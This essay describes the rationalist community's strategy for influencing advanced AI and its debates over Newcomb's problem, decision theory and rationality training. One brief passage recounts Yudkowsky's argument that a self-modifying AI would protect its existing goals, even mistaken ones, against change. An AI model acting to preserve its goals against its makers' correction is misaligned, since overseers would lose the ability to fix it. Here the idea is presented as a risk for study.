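# "Systematized Winning" and Early Credibility: How the Rationalist Community Set Out to Influence Advanced AI

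## The rationalist community and the outline of its strategy

The rationalist community is a small social and intellectual movement that grew out of a handful of blogs in the second half of the 2000s, above all the forum LessWrong. Its members live in many countries, but its in-person activity centres on the San Francisco Bay Area. They draw on experimental psychology and statistics, and their name is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes, who trusted reason above the senses. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* defines them by a shared interest in Bayesian epistemology (the study of how evidence should shift degrees of belief), cognitive bias and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Many of them came to believe early on that artificial intelligence was such a threat. Some also hoped that if they thought about it carefully for long enough,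 people would listen to them once the danger became plain. That hope can be called the early-credibility strategy.

### People and institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is the moment when machines become able to improve themselves and technology advances beyond human prediction, and the institute originally aimed to bring it closer. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had already set out the technologies and resources he thought this would require. He then changed his mind about how dangerous it would be, and by 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it was working on the risks of superhuman AI, which most scientists in the field ignored. In 2013 it took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research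 Institute (MIRI).

The interest in rationality came out of frustration with this work. Yudkowsky ran a mailing list on these subjects from about 2001. According to *History of Less Wrong*, a chronicle by community members Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, he found the other participants' reasoning exasperating. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then did the research himself but made less progress than he wanted, so he began teaching the thinking skills he believed it needed, in order to find and train people to do it. Yudkowsky gave much the same account in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), writing that after years in which the institute bogged down, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists."

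The teaching took the form of blog posts. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on how to hold accurate beliefs despite wishful thinking and overconfidence. Yudkowsky's long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, became the initial content of LessWrong, which opened in February or March 2009 (sources differ). He also wrote a very popular fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In a 2013 LessWrong survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it.

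The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began as a spin-off of MIRI. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it to teach reasoning techniques in workshops, and it held about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started the blog Slate Star Codex and later its successor, Astral Codex Ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of existential risk an academic base. Bostrom had come to worry about AI independently, so the institute was more an ally of the rationalist community than an offshoot of it.

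The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Much of the movement's effort goes to global health and animal welfare, and many effective altruists have no interest in AI. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through the rationalist forum LessWrong, but by 2020 the figure had fallen to 8.2 per cent.

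The main events run as follows.

- **2000:** Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2006:** The Singularity Institute holds its first Singularity Summit, with Stanford University; Overcoming Bias opens.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens.
- **2010:** The AI company DeepMind starts work in London.
- **2011:** Effective altruism acquires its name.
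- **2012:** CFAR begins its workshops.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI; Alexander launches Slate Star Codex, and many core writers drift away from LessWrong.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines cleverer than people.
- **2015:** OpenAI opens.
- **2016:** CFAR announces a new focus on people working to reduce AI risk.
- **2017:** A team under Oliver Habryka takes over a nearly dormant LessWrong and relaunches it.
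- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- **2024:** MIRI announces a turn to policy and public communication; Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2025:** Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
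- **July 2026:** The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors publish Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development.

### How many people

Nobody has counted the rationalists, and doing so would require first deciding who is one. Surveys give a rough minimum. In 2016, 3,060 people answered LessWrong's survey. In 2023 fewer than 600 did, of whom 218 had been to a meetup. In 2024, 5,981 people answered Alexander's survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, but only 736 identified with LessWrong without qualification, while another 2,536 chose "sort of".

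These figures are hard to compare. A community survey counts only people who see it and care enough to fill it in, the number depends on how widely the organisers advertise it, and the same person may be counted in several surveys. The drop from 2016 to 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the movement shrank. A physicist who writes about rationalism and effective altruism combined surveys, subscriber counts and charitable pledges to estimate that the two movements had about 10,000 people together, then doubled the figure to be generous. A count of everyone who has read a few of the essays would be far larger.

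Whatever its true size, the community is tiny compared with the electorate of any country, or even with the software profession. Three quarters of the respondents in 2023 were cisgender men, most were between 25 and 35, and almost half lived in the United States. More than half worked with computers, including 15.6 per cent in AI. A group this small is unlikely to decide AI policy through numbers alone, but it has a better chance of influencing the people who build AI, since some of its members are among them.

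### The terms

Yudkowsky set out the community's two basic definitions in March 2009, in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*. Epistemic rationality is skill at forming accurate beliefs, such as looking around a room and correctly judging where the bookcase is. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Yudkowsky informally called this "winning", and added that it need not come at anyone else's expense, because most people's goals include the welfare of others. A few weeks later, he condensed the idea into a slogan in *Rationality is Systematized Winning*.

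Both kinds have a mathematical standard behind them. For belief it is probability theory; for action it is decision theory, which describes how to choose given what one believes and wants. Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from experimental psychology. People who read a description of a man named Bill will sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". That cannot be right, since every accountant who plays jazz is a person who plays jazz. In symbols, for any two claims A and B,

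P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Yudkowsky conceded that no one can carry out the full calculations for a real problem. He gave this as the reason for having a whole website rather than one page of axioms. In his view, people also have to learn their own characteristic mistakes, stop deceiving themselves, and get into an emotional state in which they can face what they find.

The other two terms concern the subject he wanted to apply these skills to. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This would include a worldwide tyranny that never ended, but not a war from which civilisation recovered, however terrible. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers, or humanity, intend. In the early years Yudkowsky spoke of "friendly AI", and in 2011 he used a thought experiment to explain why the starting goals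 of a self-improving machine would matter so much. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what the pill would lead him to do. By the same reasoning, a machine able to rewrite itself would protect whatever goals it already had, presumably including goals its makers had got wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that the argument was informal. The existing mathematics of rational choice broke down when an agent reasoned about changing the part of itself that does the changing, and he was trying to close that gap.

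### The chain of links

Laid out in order, the early-credibility strategy has five links:

1. Learn to think well.
2. Use that skill to study advanced AI long before most experts take it up.
3. Earn trust through the quality of the work.
4. Be heard when AI becomes urgent.
5. Change the outcome for the better.

This outline is a reconstruction from essays, plans and recollections spanning more than twenty years, with different people contributing different parts. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) is probably the closest thing to a master plan. It states near-term goals and actions, and the institute later marked it as obsolete and replaced it with priorities for 2013.

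The first two links are Yudkowsky's. He thought people should look for a problem with high stakes, widely varying outcomes, some point of leverage and few others working on it, and in 2011 he said that no other problem realistically competed with keeping the goals of a self-improving AI stable. The third link owes more to his colleagues. Notes from February 2011, put online by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2011), list Salamon and the researcher Carl Shulman as the staff working to place the group's ideas in academic publications, partly to "improve our prestige". The Singularity Institute, whose offices were then four apartments in Berkeley, was already telling supporters that its research and academic outreach had "set the agenda" for making advanced machine intelligence beneficial.

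Only the fourth link changed. In 2011 Yudkowsky planned to finish a book on rationality, spend a year or more on mathematics, solve the decision theory of self-modifying systems, and then build the AI. For that he needed donors and colleagues more than a hearing from governments or companies, and the same February notes describe him going to a conference to make contacts for a future team. By January 2024 MIRI was instead asking for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which only other people can deliver.

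Plan A belongs to this later phase. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander argued that governments cannot regulate or react well without some idea of what they are aiming for, and that hardly anyone has one. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Kokotajlo's view that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that "is probably not going to listen." This is a weaker hope than the one in the fourth link.

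The people who run the forum are open about the fifth. They tell newcomers that the team works on LessWrong mainly to make the results of powerful AI good. In *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), Ruben Bloom described the ambition more broadly as building a community, a culture and a technology for intellectual progress on the world's most pressing problems.

Yudkowsky's jazz example applies to the strategy itself. The chance that all five links hold is no higher than the chance that the weakest one does. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about one time in three. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out other routes to influence. For example, a sound technical result might help an AI company whose engineers had never heard of its author or cared about his reputation.

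People could join the community without accepting the chain. For the first few months, Yudkowsky banned discussion of friendly AI and the singularity on LessWrong so that they would not become the site's main subject. In *Common Interest of Many Causes* he wrote that many of the rationalists he created would take no interest in his project, "and that's fine". He imagined atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana sending their supporters to the same teaching material, with each cause gaining a little from the others' efforts. Some readers believed him and said that the forum would go on thriving if all talk of the singularity stopped. Hanson, his partner on Overcoming Bias, disagreed with him about how an AI takeoff would go.

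Some people who did care about AI also had doubts. One writer on LessWrong imagined a working solution to alignment that added ten per cent to the cost of training a system, and asked whether the industry would adopt it. The writer also asked what would be different later if campaigners could not persuade companies to accept a little inconvenience for the sake of safety now.

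## What "rationality is systematized winning" meant

Learning to think well, the first link in the chain, requires a way to tell good thinking from bad. Yudkowsky judged thinking by whether it wins. His slogan, "rationality is systematized winning," came out of an argument about a puzzle in decision theory. Out of context it sounds like advice on getting ahead, and many readers took it that way. It is hard to say what Yudkowsky meant without working through the puzzle.

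### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the puzzle but never published it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version of April 2009, a superhuman being called Omega puts two boxes in front of a player. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player can take only box B or take both boxes. Omega has already predicted which she will do. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that she would take both. Omega has played many times and has been right 99 times out of 100. It has now left, and nothing the player does can change what is in box B.

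| | Omega predicted "box B only" | Omega predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes box B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they split almost evenly on what it is. Newcomb himself would have taken only box B. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), his former collaborator Benford recalled him asking why anyone would fight a "God-like being".

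The argument for taking one box is based on expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Omega's 99 per cent accuracy holds for both kinds of player, the two choices have these expected values:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Taking one box is worth ninety times as much as taking both. If R is Omega's accuracy, one box is worth R × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The two are equal when R is 0.5005, so one box is worth more even if Omega is only slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks he was wrong and that many people would still take only one.

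The calculation assumes that the 99 per cent figure applies to this particular player, given everything she knows about herself. Neal discusses a case where it doesn't. A philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes. She can work out that box B is empty before she decides, so the predictor's excellent record with other people gives her no reason to give up $1,000.

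### The case for both boxes

Evidential decision theory, the reasoning behind the $990,000 figure, ranks each act by how good the news would be that one had done it. Causal decision theory ranks acts only by what they bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious acts and efficacious ones. Taking one box is auspicious because it is strong evidence that a million dollars is waiting, but it does not put the money there.

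Before she chooses, the player assigns probability p to box B being full. Her choice cannot affect the contents, so a causal decision theorist uses the same p for both options.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. Omega's accuracy does not enter the comparison, so raising it from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent does not change a causal decision theorist's choice.

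Yudkowsky described this as the dominant view in decision theory, which is fair for specialists but not for philosophers in general. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one. Among the 48 decision theorists surveyed, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown on LessWrong.

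Specialists who favor taking both boxes do not all have the same reasons. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the principle behind the standard argument and offer another argument for the same choice. Neal takes both boxes in any version that someone could stage with present-day technology, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the player cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy, and the copy's choice causes the box to be full or empty. In that case, Neal says, even a causal decision theorist should take one box.

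### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, published on 31 January 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN." He complained that philosophers had started from an idea of what a reasonable choice looks like, then defended it even when the people who followed it predictably ended up with less money. He proposed instead to find out which agents end up with the most money, develop a theory of why they do, and use that theory to decide what counts as reasonable.

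His main target was a dialogue from a book by the philosopher James Joyce. In it, Rachel has taken the sure $1,000 in a Newcomb problem, and Irene has refused it and become rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says yes, because then she would have had a million dollars on offer. She envies Irene's options but still thinks that taking the $1,000 was right for someone in her own position.

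Yudkowsky thought this distinction was an evasion. Irene got rich just by being someone who takes one box, and Rachel could have been that too. His definition of rationality included never ending up envious of another person's "mere choices". Rachel may envy someone's genes, since nobody chooses those, but if she envies a decision, she should make the same one.

Even causal decision theorists agree that a player who could commit to taking one box before Omega made its prediction should do so, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. Yudkowsky was thinking about machines that can rewrite their own code, which could easily make such commitments. A two-boxing machine that expected to meet a predictor would rewrite itself to take one box. He thought a theory of rational choice was flawed if its own followers would want to discard it in advance. He admitted that this argument was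 not conclusive without a worked-out alternative theory, which he said he had but wrote too slowly to publish.

Yudkowsky's post of 3 April 2009 turned the argument into a general rule. If an agent you call irrational is beating you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you mean by rational. The rule excludes lucky wins, so one rich lottery winner does not show that buying tickets was wise.

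### Lewis's reply

The strongest reply had appeared a quarter of a century earlier, in the philosopher David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis answered the question in his title on behalf of people who take both boxes. They never had a choice about the million, he wrote, because the box that could have held it was already empty when they chose, and $1,000 was the most they could get. They were poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it in advance, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

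In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells made the reply more vivid by changing what the predictor looks for. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box whenever he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and makes about $1,000,000 each time. Green, who does not, takes both boxes and makes about $1,000. Blue is much richer, yet gives up $1,000 a month and gains nothing by it. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of good decisions only among people who had the same opportunities.

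He also built a case in which that condition holds and the evidential decision theorist ends up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. She can first look at a light, which gives a partial clue both to the contents and to whether a reliable predictor expected her to pay. Whether the light is on or off, paying would then be evidence of better contents, raising her estimate of their value by slightly more than $3,000. An evidential decision theorist who looked would therefore pay. Foreseeing this, she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and makes $1,000 on average.

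This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that judging decision theories by their payoffs leads straight to evidential decision theory. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who also rejected that theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains why with a second puzzle, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up something she enjoys and is no healthier for it. The agent who does best overall smokes in this puzzle and takes one box in Newcomb's, and neither standard theory leads to both choices.

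Under their alternative, the agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but nobody would imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Omega has in effect run the player's reasoning, so when she imagines deciding differently, she should imagine Omega's prediction changing too. The lesion has not run the agent's reasoning, so she should not imagine it changing with her decision, and she may as well smoke.

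This gave Yudkowsky a direct answer to Lewis. In 2008 he had imagined a being who rewards only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. Someone who picks the same option for another reason gets nothing. That being would be rewarding a kind of thinking, whereas Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they decide. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers."

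The answer works well against the charge that Omega has a grudge against rationality. It works less well against Wells, because it depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. In his version, the predictor scans for a brain feature that people who take one box tend to have. Such a scan looks more like a test for the lesion than like a second calculator, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's own distinction, it is not obvious that a player facing it should leave the $1,000. The 2009 post describes Omega as a being that is right 99 times in 100, which fits either kind of predictor.

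Their theory also has drawbacks. Suppose box B is transparent too and the player can see the million inside. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, she should still leave the $1,000 behind, and they concede that people will find this odd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats it as a plain mistake, since a player who takes both boxes is guaranteed to be $1,000 better off. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that no decision theory does best in every situation, because a mind reader could always punish people for holding it. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how she arrived at it. They have not managed to define fairness precisely.

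Lewis called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show that both sides must accept that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, but he could not. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will reward whichever choice an evidential decision theorist considers irrational. Once she believes him, that choice has the higher expected payoff, so she must consider it rational, which contradicts the announcement. A predictor can knowingly and openly reserve his riches for people who reject causal decision theory, but not for people who reject evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theorists can therefore still regard their wealth as evidence, while Lewis's side regards it as irrelevant. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, also concludes that it does not resolve the debate.

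### Four readings of the slogan

People who repeat the slogan may mean any of four things: a test of decision theories, a warning against consoling oneself for losses, a definition of rationality, or a promise of personal success. Yudkowsky meant the test and the warning, was more careful about the definition, and rejected the promise.

As a test of decision theories, the slogan concerns idealised agents. A theory fails if agents who follow it can foresee that they will do worse than others only because of their decisions. Academic philosophers have discussed similar tests. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that getting rich in Newcomb problems does not vindicate evidential decision theory, because the theory does not also succeed in other kinds of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the lesion problem. However this debate is resolved, it will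 not show whether people who have read the Sequences do better at work than people who have not.

In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky worried about the rationalist who keeps losing but sticks to the methods he was taught, telling himself that he behaved impeccably in an unfair world. "Not whine, win," he wrote. Repeated losses should make a person suspect his methods before he blames the universe. Likewise, a respectable opinion is not reasonable if it plainly contradicts the facts. A causal decision theorist could agree with all of this and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the advice doesn't depend on an exotic decision theory. It is sensible, and probably the most useful part of the slogan.

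The LessWrong wiki entry *Rationality is Systematized Winning* comes closest to a definition. It says that the rational algorithm is "to do what works", and that it is irrational to cling to a cherished "ritual of cognition" once an alternative systematically gives better results. This stops people from mistaking a style of thinking, such as being formal or unemotional, for the ability to get things right. But if "rational" just means "whatever wins", then rationality wins by definition, and the definition doesn't tell anyone which method to use.

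Yudkowsky noticed this difficulty in 2008. He wrote that one cannot define rationality both as winning and as Bayesian probability theory plus decision theory, because the two might differ. He therefore used the word for his current beliefs about what wins. Those beliefs were Bayesian, but he said he would abandon Bayes if it systematically earned less than some alternative because of the decisions it led to. On this account, the slogan is a commitment to revise one's methods when they do badly, and it does not guarantee that the present methods are good.

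One reader of the 2009 post thought the definition led to a paradox. If being rational means winning, and Omega put the million in box B only for irrational people, a rational player would have to be irrational. Lewis's predictor who changes sides had already faced much the same problem. If "irrational" means "does not win", Omega is promising to make losers win, which is impossible. If it means something else, such as failing to reason in an approved way, Omega is paying for a style of reasoning, and Yudkowsky had already agreed that such games are unfair.

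Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he might have to stop saying "Rationalists should win" because people seemed to think that anyone who declared himself a rationalist would at once acquire "an invincible spirit" and get whatever he wanted without effort. The confusion was still common enough in 2012 for another LessWrong writer to post a correction, *Rationality and Winning*. According to the post, rationality does predict success in life, but only weakly, at least at the levels that people could then be trained to reach. Inheriting a billion dollars, or being born and raised to have an excellent work ethic, would bring success more reliably. The rule against envy covered only other people's choices, so readers could still envy their money, intelligence and self-control.

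Some commenters thought this excused rationalists too easily. One defined instrumental rationality as being good at acting to achieve one's goals. By that standard, a person who knows what he should do but keeps putting it off is not very rational, however well he reasons. The objection seems right, though it does not apply to inherited wealth. Determining how much rationality training helps people succeed requires evidence, not thought experiments. Some members, including a commenter on *No, Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?*, would rather the community focus on seeking the truth than on winning.

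### Expected and actual winning

Several readers of the 2009 post made the simpler objection that agents control their choices but not the results. A rational agent therefore maximises what she *expects* to win, they said, and whether she does win depends partly on luck. A commenter on *Rationality and Winning* illustrated this with Lottery Planet, where nearly everyone is miserable and the only escape is a lottery whose tickets cost more than they are worth on average. Every happy person there bought a ticket, but buying one was still a bad decision, as the many losers show.

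The reply was that "expected" can become an excuse. A person could raise her expected winnings by persuading herself that her lottery ticket was likely to win. Another reader's example was a bet on two dice that pays $100 if they add up to less than 5 and costs $10 if they add up to more than 5. To someone who has seen neither die, the bet is worth about $9.44 on average. To someone who has glimpsed a six, it is a certain loss of $10. If the aim were a high expectation, it would be better not to look. But people want the money, and an expectation is useful only if it is an honest estimate of how much they will get.

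So both sides were partly right. Expected results are the proper standard for judging a single decision, and actual results are evidence about whether the expectations were any good. That evidence gets stronger as results accumulate, and the word "systematized" is important to the slogan because repetition separates skill from luck. Suppose a gambler wins 55 per cent of her even-money bets in the long run. After ten bets, there is still about a one in four chance that she has lost more often than she has won. After a thousand, that chance is below one in a thousand.

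Returning to the subject in December 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had thought harder about how the internet takes phrases out of context, he would have chosen more technical words that gave less of an illusion of understanding. He now described how much someone is currently winning as "a sanity check on the maximum amount of rational you can claim". He added that anyone who says the winning strategy is not the most rational one should check both their reasoning and what they mean by their words.

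This is a much weaker claim than the slogan appears to make. Losing is evidence against a person's rationality, but winning does not prove it, so the lottery millionaire gets no credit for judgement. Even the upper limit has to allow for some luck, as the gambler's first ten bets show. The restatement also makes it harder to judge the early-credibility strategy by its outcome. An attempt to influence how the world handles advanced AI happens only once, so good thinkers could fail at it and poor ones could succeed. Their judgement is easier to assess from things they did many times, such as making predictions.

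## Whether training in rationality makes people more successful

Yudkowsky rejected the promise of personal success, but some of his fiction encouraged readers to expect it. In his stories about a future school of rationality, five students have a month to work out quantum gravity, and their teacher complains that Einstein took ten years to develop general relativity. Some readers took this as a rough guide to what training could do. In *Why Aren't Rationalists Winning (Again)* (2025), one of them recalls expecting gains perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as large, which would still have amounted to a superpower. He had been working on his biases since 2012. By his own account, he was doing well with money and technical work and badly in his social life, both of which had been true before he started.

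Scott Alexander had warned against such hopes sixteen years earlier in *Extreme Rationality* (2009), published six days after Yudkowsky's post on systematized winning. He distinguished the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person from "x-rationality", the additional rationality someone gains by formally studying techniques like those on LessWrong. He had no doubt that ordinary good sense is useful, but he found almost no evidence that x-rationality had practical benefits such as money, status or scientific discoveries. When a LessWrong reader asked others to list what they had gained, only a handful replied, and most of their gains weren't very practical. Alexander himself had gained a good deal of mental clarity but could think of almost no other benefit.

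He gave several reasons why better thinking might not bring more success. He suspected that most people run out of willpower long before they run out of good ideas, so having more good ideas would not help them. He also thought that people who talk nonsense about politics become quite shrewd when their own money is involved. Much practical skill is also unconscious. Nobody gets good at pool by studying calculus, though calculus describes how the balls move. And success depends on so many other things, from height to social skills, that x-rationality might matter no more than dressing well.

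Alexander tested this on himself for a few days by counting his conscious decisions. He noted which he had made rationally, which x-rationality had a serious chance of changing, and whether he followed through. He made fewer conscious decisions than he had thought and almost never used x-rationality. When he did use it, he often ignored his conclusions. He admitted that the experiment was badly controlled. A commenter replied that there was plenty of room for improvement, since people spend years training for a job without looking up what it pays, and avoid swimming for fear of sharks but drive when they are tired.

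### How small is a correlation of 0.1?

Alexander guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was "probably closer to 0.1 than to 1", or perhaps 0.2 in a business like finance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together. At 0.1, differences in x-rationality would account for only 1 per cent of the variation in success, because that share is the square of the correlation.

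That need not be negligible, as the blogger Jacob Falkovich showed in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019). He used the incomes that readers of Slate Star Codex had reported in Alexander's survey. The correlation between income and having come to the blog from LessWrong was −0.01. When he raised the income of every LessWrong reader in the data by 25 per cent, the correlation rose only to 0.02. He calculated that he would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1. Incomes vary so widely that even a large rise for the LessWrong readers barely changes the correlation.

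The survey can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it provides no evidence of one either, because the correlation Falkovich found was slightly negative. He argued that rationality might make people 3 per cent better off each year, which would compound to about 25 per cent in eight years and nearly threefold by late middle age. The arithmetic is right, but the 3 per cent was an illustration, and few skills keep producing gains at a constant rate for decades.

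Alexander later narrowed his objection in a reply to Falkovich, saying he had been arguing against people who expected near-miracles, such as becoming billionaires with little work. He was less opposed to the idea that rationalists could become 10 per cent better at things if they put in as much effort as any other method would require.

### Whether anything was left to find

Alexander's remaining doubt was that people have tried very hard to get money, friends and lovers for thousands of years, so if sitting and thinking could produce a much better method, someone would probably have found it already. He added that evolution had shaped the human brain for exactly these goals. Doctors do badly on a textbook exercise about the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, yet they usually diagnose real patients well enough. He expected rationality to help most with questions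 far from everyday life, such as philosophy or choosing a charity, where fewer people had looked and mistakes did the thinker little harm.

Another LessWrong writer made a similar point by imagining a man who goes to college, marries, has four children, earns $120,000 a year and votes for his favourite party. The man does very well by historical standards just by doing what society expects. Civilisation has already systematised winning for him, so a rationalist who wants his attention has to offer something better than the default.

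The best counterexample to Alexander's argument is a technique called the implementation intention, which CFAR taught as the "trigger-action plan". For example, a person decides to put on her running shoes when she gets home from work, rather than just resolving to exercise more. One of Alexander's critics said that this was an almost comically simple idea with a large measured effect, yet psychologists had described it clearly only in 1999. If people had already found everything useful, they should have found this centuries ago. Alexander said that the example confused him and that the critic might be right. One such technique is enough to show that people had not already found everything useful, but not that there are many more to find.

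Others defended rationality mainly as a way to avoid stupid losses. Falkovich said that it kept him away from media outrage and kept his savings in index funds. Alexander replied that if "invest in index funds" counted as rationalist self-help, then almost any good advice would. He agreed that, by that standard, the community had improved his life, partly by giving him better friends. Falkovich answered that many people miss even obvious advice. He described friends in New York, similar in age and intelligence to his rationalist friends, who picked shares on instinct and remembered only the winners, or stayed in jobs they hated because they had no method for deciding to leave.

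The default works only if the next fifty years resemble the last fifty. A rationalist might notice sooner than other people that AI could threaten a career that seemed safe, but one member who worked on AI questioned how much that helps. LessWrong had taught him to distrust both the old career advice and the experts' new predictions, but it had not taught him what to do instead. This had sometimes left him unable to decide, when picking something and getting on with it would probably have worked better.

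### Dropping the slogan

By November 2018 Alexander wanted to abandon the slogan "rationalists should win". *No, Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* had argued that the community was good at finding out what was true but bad at everything else that success requires, such as managing time and dealing with people, and that rationalists should learn those skills from competent businesspeople. In a comment on the post, Alexander objected that the slogan had begun as a test for decision theories and then turned the community into a self-help group.

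He granted that the reasoning behind this looked sound. People good at working out what is true should also be good at working out what to do, and so should succeed more often. But he wrote that this "doesn't resemble reality", given that Donald Trump kept being more successful than every psychologist in the world combined. He compared the situation to early medicine, when Hippocrates and other clever men replaced traditional herbs with reasonable-sounding theories and their patients did worse. Doctors needed two thousand years of basic research to overtake the village healers.

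Alexander also thought that self-help damages a community's judgement. Most techniques sound plausible and help somebody, but hardly anyone can afford the large trials that would show which ones work. Members were already recommending chakras to each other. A self-help group attracts people who want self-help, so he feared that after ten years different people would be deciding whether to go back to seeking the truth. He thought the community's strength lay in working out ideas such as effective altruism and persuading others that they were right, and that the people who then staffed the organisations were about as effective as anyone else.

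This suits the early-credibility strategy better than the promise of personal success does. A group that hopes to be heard about a new technology needs to judge that technology accurately, and its members can do so without being unusually rich or popular. They still need somebody to run an office and talk to officials, and the businesspeople would do that work.

Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion by considering how to teach rationality. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, he argued that a teacher who judges a course by whether students are winning at life will wait years for an answer, and that luck and circumstance will probably obscure it. The course would also drift towards generic self-help, because much of what helps people in life, like working hard and copying sensible neighbours, has little to do with reasoning. He thought rationality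 most useful where information is scarce and common wisdom falls short, as in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic or in research on AI alignment. He wanted exercises to train people's judgement about unfamiliar research problems.

He is right about the noise. If the true correlation between training and success were 0.1, a study would need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. A reader who traded for a living objected that some ways of winning, such as poker and trading, give quick and clear feedback. They do, and they may be good places to practise, but skill at poker is only weak evidence of skill at running a company or choosing a spouse.

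### What the studies found

CFAR taught these techniques to paying customers and tried to measure the results. In 2012 it ran a small trial, admitting 15 applicants to a workshop at random and using 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Participants had gained emotional stability and confidence that they could handle problems, but CFAR had measured many outcomes on few people, which makes false positives likely. The trial was also so small that it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if training moved the average person from the 50th percentile to at least about the 84th.

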